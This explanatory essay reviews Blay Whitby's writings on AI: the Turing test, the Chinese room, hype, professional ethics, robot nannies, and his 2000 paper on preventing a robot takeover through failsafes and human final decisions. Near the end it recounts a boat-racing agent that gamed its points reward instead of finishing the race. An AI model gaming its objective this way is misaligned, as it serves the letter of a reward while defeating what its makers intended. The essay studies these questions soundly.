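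Most of the speakers in London had come round to a similar view, and the meeting agreed that it was time to retire the test as an unhelpful distraction, almost Whitby's phrase. Peter Millican, who had co-edited the book containing Whitby's chapter, said ELIZA had shown that deceiving people was much easier than expected, which somewhat undermined the test. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, granted that they "pretty arguably" pass it but still called them "deeply flawed imitators". But Whitby had declared the matter closed 35 years too early. The Stanford encyclopedia's general entry, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the energy behind attempts to pass the test, and behind disputes over whether a machine already has, as "if anything stronger than ever".

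### Imitation as a way to build tools

Language models are a harder case for Whitby's claim that imitating people is unproductive. They learn by predicting the next word of texts that people mostly wrote, which is perhaps the most direct way to imitate human writing, and they have become very useful software. Whitby's quip that the world already has plenty of natural intelligence also looks weaker now, because someone who wants a tenancy agreement explained at midnight for almost nothing will have trouble finding a person to do it.

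Whitby's argument holds up better as advice about goals. Developers use imitation to give a model its abilities, then train it further to follow instructions and be helpful. They also generally want it to admit that it is a machine. The encyclopedia points out that a machine that refused to lie would lose the imitation game as soon as the judge asked whether it was a machine. A good assistant therefore has to behave differently from a good player of the game, as Whitby's distinction between tools and statues would suggest.

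Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, describes one camp that sees language models as intelligent agents and another that sees them as "cultural technologies", comparable to libraries. We wouldn't normally say that the Library of Congress knows more than any person alive. If the second camp is right, a chatbot is a tool that happens to resemble a person.

Imitation can also hold a system back. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning to predict the moves of strong human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. It won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee.

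Mathematics also supports Whitby's view. In 2026 AI systems proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades. These proofs are valuable because no person had found them, and a program can check a formal proof whether or not its author resembles a mathematician. In a 2013 talk on why it is so hard to make human-like AI mathematicians, the philosopher Aaron Sloman argued that computers still lacked the human ability to think geometrically, despite "staggering advances" in automated proof. But an AI system doesn't need to think like a human mathematician to prove a new theorem, just as an aircraft doesn't need to flap its wings to fly. Still, the systems that proved the 2026 results had learned from a vast amount of human mathematics, so they are less alien than the comparison with aircraft implies.

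### The Chinese room

Even a machine that is useful and convincing might understand nothing. The philosopher John Searle argued this in 1980 with a thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and the person looks up the shapes of the characters in the rulebook and passes back good answers, also in Chinese. The people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the person inside understands none of it. Searle concluded that a computer likewise has syntax (rules for handling symbols) but no semantics (what the symbols mean).

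Whitby disputed this at a 2013 conference in Oxford. In the abstract of "Computers, Semantics, and Arbitrariness", printed in *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2013), he called the claim that computers have syntax but no semantics a "familiar dogma" and an unusual thing to say about any logical system. He argued that suitably embodied and enactive systems can have semantics in the same sense as humans and animals. An embodied system has a body, and an enactive one makes sense of the world by acting in it. For example, a robot that looks for a cup, picks it up and notices when it is empty has a connection between the word "cup" and actual cups. The person in the room has no such connection for the Chinese word.

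Searle had already answered an argument of this type. He imagined the room inside a robot, with some of the incoming characters supplied by its camera and some of the outgoing ones moving its arms. The person in the room still only matches shapes and has no idea that any of them concern a cup. Whitby's side can respond that the person's ignorance doesn't show that the robot lacks understanding, because no single part of a human brain understands Chinese either. Neither side has an experiment that would settle this, since both expect the robot to behave the same way.

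Whitby's condition at least separates some current systems from others. A chatbot that has only handled text has no body and does not act on the things it describes, so his 2013 argument gives no reason to credit it with meaning, however well it plays the imitation game. The argument applies more naturally to a robot that uses a language model to interpret what its cameras see and to decide how to move.

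## Social effects, exaggeration and the future of AI

Whitby seems to have kept predictions out of most of the guide. A Goodreads reader wrote in 2017 that Whitby tried to stay factual until "near the very end". Another reader, in 2016, found the ideas about where the technology might lead intriguing but predictable. The book ends with "Present and future trends", which follows a chapter called "AI diffuses".

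### How AI spread unnoticed

The chapter "AI diffuses" is probably at least partly about AI's ideas spreading into other sciences, since its reading list is about consciousness, cognitive science and the evolution of the mind. A Goodreads reader noted in December 2012 that branches of AI had crossed into other disciplines, and Orman wrote that the part on cognitive science compares the human brain with software on supercomputers. The chapter's title also suggests technology spreading into homes and offices, and Whitby may have covered that too, since the Perlego description of *Artificial Intelligence* mentions AI's "pervasive impact" on daily life.

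In *The Myth of AI Failure* (2003), a research report dated five months after the guide, Whitby wrote that almost everyone in the developed world used technology derived from AI every day. Few people noticed because it was inside other things, such as programs that analysed financial transactions or animated characters in computer games. Whitby thought this showed how successful AI had been. He also credited AI with inspiring other disciplines, "from linguistics to biology".

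Whitby's main example was data mining. In the 1980s researchers tried to get machines to learn for themselves, to avoid the slow and expensive work of collecting rules for expert systems. They didn't achieve anything like human learning, but they produced many programs that could find patterns in messy data. Whitby compared them to Columbus, who failed to find a short route to India but reached America. In the late 1990s developers combined the best of these programs and made them easy to use, just as businesses were building up electronic records too large for anyone to search by hand. A supermarket, for example, could find out which products people tended to buy together.

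AI is much easier to notice now, because people who type a question to a chatbot know they are using AI. But the hidden kind that Whitby described is still in use. For example, a bank may use a neural network to check every card payment made by someone who has never opened a chatbot.

### Exaggerated claims

In the same report Whitby argued that exaggeration eventually damages the field it was meant to promote. Leading researchers promise too much too soon, and when the results don't arrive, people conclude that AI has failed and overlook what it has achieved. Whitby called the wildly optimistic estimates "reprehensible and unfortunate". His argument has good historical support. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and British funding for the field shrank.

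Whitby thought two groups had added to the impression that AI had failed. Some philosophers, such as Hubert Dreyfus, assumed that AI's goal was to copy human intelligence and then pointed out that it hadn't done so. Some researchers, such as Rodney Brooks, made older approaches look hopeless to promote their own. Whitby answered the researchers by again citing data mining, where a single commercial package could contain symbolic methods, neural networks and evolutionary methods, although supporters of each had called the others failures.

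That is a good answer, but Whitby exaggerated too. He thought it reasonable to count all modern computing as AI technology, partly because Turing and other pioneers had wanted to understand human intelligence. By that standard a payroll program is a success for AI, and it is hard to see what would count as a failure. The guide may also contain an exaggeration. In April 2025 a Goodreads reader praised it for acknowledging that pornography is "basically the only reason AI is advancing". That is not true of AI in general, and NASA paid for some of the guide's own examples, so either Whitby overstated the point or the reader did.

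People can believe too much about AI, but they can also dismiss too much as hype. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. By 1985 his prediction had proved badly wrong. Whitby made the opposite mistake in 2003 when he wrote that machine learning, as researchers first conceived it, had "proved an impossible goal". Those researchers wanted programs to acquire knowledge of the world without people writing it all down for them, and large language models now do this. In Whitby's defence, he also described the goal as learning as effectively as people do, and a language model has to process far more words than a child ever hears. But two decades of disappointing results showed only that the goal was difficult. His failed forecast about the Turing test was a similar mistake.

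Oneworld, the guide's publisher, changed the tone of its description between editions. The 2003 description promised a discussion of AI's social and ethical implications, with the main controversies treated "in an unsensational manner". The 2008 description begins "Tomorrow begins right here" and goes on to computers that perform surgery and the film *Terminator*, in which machines try to exterminate humanity. It no longer mentions ethics, although the book's text probably changed very little. Publishers usually write these descriptions, and Whitby is unlikely to have chosen the *Terminator* comparison. In 2000 he had complained that sensational reports of robot takeovers gave the public a distorted picture of AI.

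### The duties of the people who build AI

Whitby's interest in professional conduct goes back to the 1988 handbook, and after the guide came out he applied it to particular kinds of machine. In 2008, still at the University of Sussex, he published "Computing Machinery and Morality", about programs that advise on patient care or on who is entitled to social benefits. He asked when people would accept a moral judgement from a machine, rather than whether a machine could really make one, as philosophers tend to ask. He argued that people would accept such judgements in some circumstances, so the practical problems were already urgent whichever way the philosophers' question was answered. One of these problems is that a computer can seem impartial while reproducing its designers' prejudices.

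In *Sometimes it's hard to be a robot*, from the same year, Whitby discussed people who abuse robots, especially ones that look human. He wanted designers to take a position on whether it is acceptable to treat such a robot in ways that would be wrong with a person, how much violent or sexual abuse to allow before condemning the user, and whether to try to prevent abuse through design. He wanted professional codes to change "as a matter of urgency". Alan Dix, a specialist in how people use computers, pointed out in *Response to "Sometimes it's hard to be a robot"* (2008) that Whitby's moral question is largely about harm to third parties. If a boy kicks a robot that cries out, the main worry is how he will treat his sister.

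In 2010 Whitby joined a group of researchers, lawyers and others that two British research councils had brought together to discuss robotics. The group drew up a set of Principles of Robotics, an update of the three laws that the novelist Isaac Asimov had invented for fictional robots. Asimov's laws tell robots how to behave. The new ones, wrote Alan Winfield (2011), a roboticist in the group, were "not laws for robots, but guiding principles for roboticists". The draft that Winfield posted has five principles, which in short are:

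1. Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and should design and operate robots to comply with the law, including privacy law, as far as practicable.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and it should be clear that a robot is a machine.
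5. For every robot, it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible.

The fourth principle forbids only deception that exploits vulnerable people. Prescott, in *Robots are not just tools*, noted that some philosophers consider every companion robot deceptive, because a robot cannot really be anyone's friend. Even if they are right, the principle would not necessarily rule out all such robots, since an adult who knows exactly what the robot is doesn't seem to be a victim. The principle does not settle the case of a person with dementia who is told every morning that the robot is a machine and has forgotten by lunchtime.

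### The argument about robot nannies

Whitby's argument for professional codes is clearest in the case of robots that look after children. Noel Sharkey, who had endorsed the guide, and Amanda Sharkey warned that small children left almost entirely to robots could suffer psychological harm. When a journal invited replies, Whitby wrote "Oversold, unregulated, and unethical". Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) described his reasoning in their answer to critics, *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*.

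Whitby imagined parents who buy a robot with good intentions and may even limit the time their child spends alone with it. But because they work long hours, they gradually relax the limits. They never decide to let a machine bring up their child, so their initial good intentions offer little protection. Whitby also thought British law was inadequate, and that without guidelines commercial pressure would encourage unethical designs. He therefore wanted professional bodies to adopt codes of conduct that would slow manufacturers down until proper regulation was in place. He didn't want to excuse bad parents, but he thought society had too often failed to hold designers and programmers responsible for the harm their products did. Professional bodies could stop manufacturers from blaming only the parents.

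Other contributors objected to regulation. Javier Movellan, a robotics researcher, thought the proposal insulted parents and teachers, and recalled the early rule requiring a man with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle. The Sharkeys replied that one silly rule is no argument against traffic laws. Wendell Wallach, who writes on the ethics of technology, objected more persuasively that a new technology changes quickly, so early rules may hinder progress and address problems that would have gone away anyway. He also expected manufacturers to evade the rules by selling the same robot as an educational toy.

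Whitby's proposal avoids some of these difficulties. A professional body can usually revise a code faster than a parliament can amend a law, and a duty on designers applies however the product is labelled. Enforcement is the bigger problem. A doctor who breaks the profession's rules can lose the right to practise, but a British programmer doesn't need a licence and may never join a professional body. A code would therefore mostly restrain people already inclined to be careful.

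It is also unclear how serious the danger was. Bryson, in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, agreed with the Sharkeys on many points but warned that exaggerating a threat is no more helpful than trivialising it. The Sharkeys were looking 5 to 15 years ahead, though they cautioned that nobody could be precise about dates. That period ended in 2025, and robots that look after small children are still not common in homes. But many families now have a chatbot that a child can talk to for hours, and they probably got it for some other purpose. Whitby seems to have been right about how such a machine would get into the home, though it isn't a robot.

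### Partner or master

Whitby was nevertheless hopeful about AI's future. A Goodreads reader reported in October 2015 that Whitby expected AI to be "a partner to make our lives better and not a master". The last chapter's reading list covers robots taking over, and another reader listed "world domination" among the book's topics, so he had evidently considered the alternative. No reader has described his reasons, but he had given some in *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover* (2000), published three years before the guide.

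That paper was mainly a reply to writers such as Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics who expected machines to become much more intelligent than people and then rule them. In the section *The possibility of robot domination*, Whitby accepted that such a takeover was logically possible. The social scientist Perri 6 had argued that it wasn't, because machines would need judgement and the ability to act together, and could get these only by becoming full members of human society. Whitby was not convinced that purely rational machines would be incapable of either.

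Whitby denied that a takeover by machines was inevitable or even probable. In *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, he pointed out that the most intelligent people do not generally rule human societies, so intelligence alone doesn't bring power. Machines would also need a motive to take control of humanity, which would be a lot of work, and Whitby saw no reason to think they would automatically want to do it. He suspected that people who assumed so were projecting human motives onto them.

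Whitby compared preventing a machine takeover to preventing crime, by denying machines the motive, means and opportunity. He recommended failsafe mechanisms and leaving final decisions to humans. In the paper's closing section, *A metaphor*, he advised against connecting machines to the world "without good reason and confidence". He also described a gentler way to lose control, in which people value comfort so much that they come to depend on machines and more or less willingly let them take over.

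For most users in 2026, AI is much closer to a partner than a master. More than a billion people use it, typically for help with things they have chosen to do, such as writing a letter or fixing a program. The comfortable dependence that Whitby described is harder to rule out, because to the user it would seem much like having a good assistant.

AI systems do sometimes act against their makers' wishes, though. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained on a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but scored higher than human players usually did.

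The program was built only to collect points, which fits Whitby's view that machines would not automatically try to dominate people. But the example also makes his argument about motive less reassuring than it seemed in 2000, because a machine that does not seek power can still do damage if its makers reward it for slightly the wrong thing.

The boat existed only in a game, so it harmed nobody. If a similar program steered a real boat, Whitby's advice about connecting machines to the world would apply, and the people who built the program would be responsible for any collision under the second Principle of Robotics.
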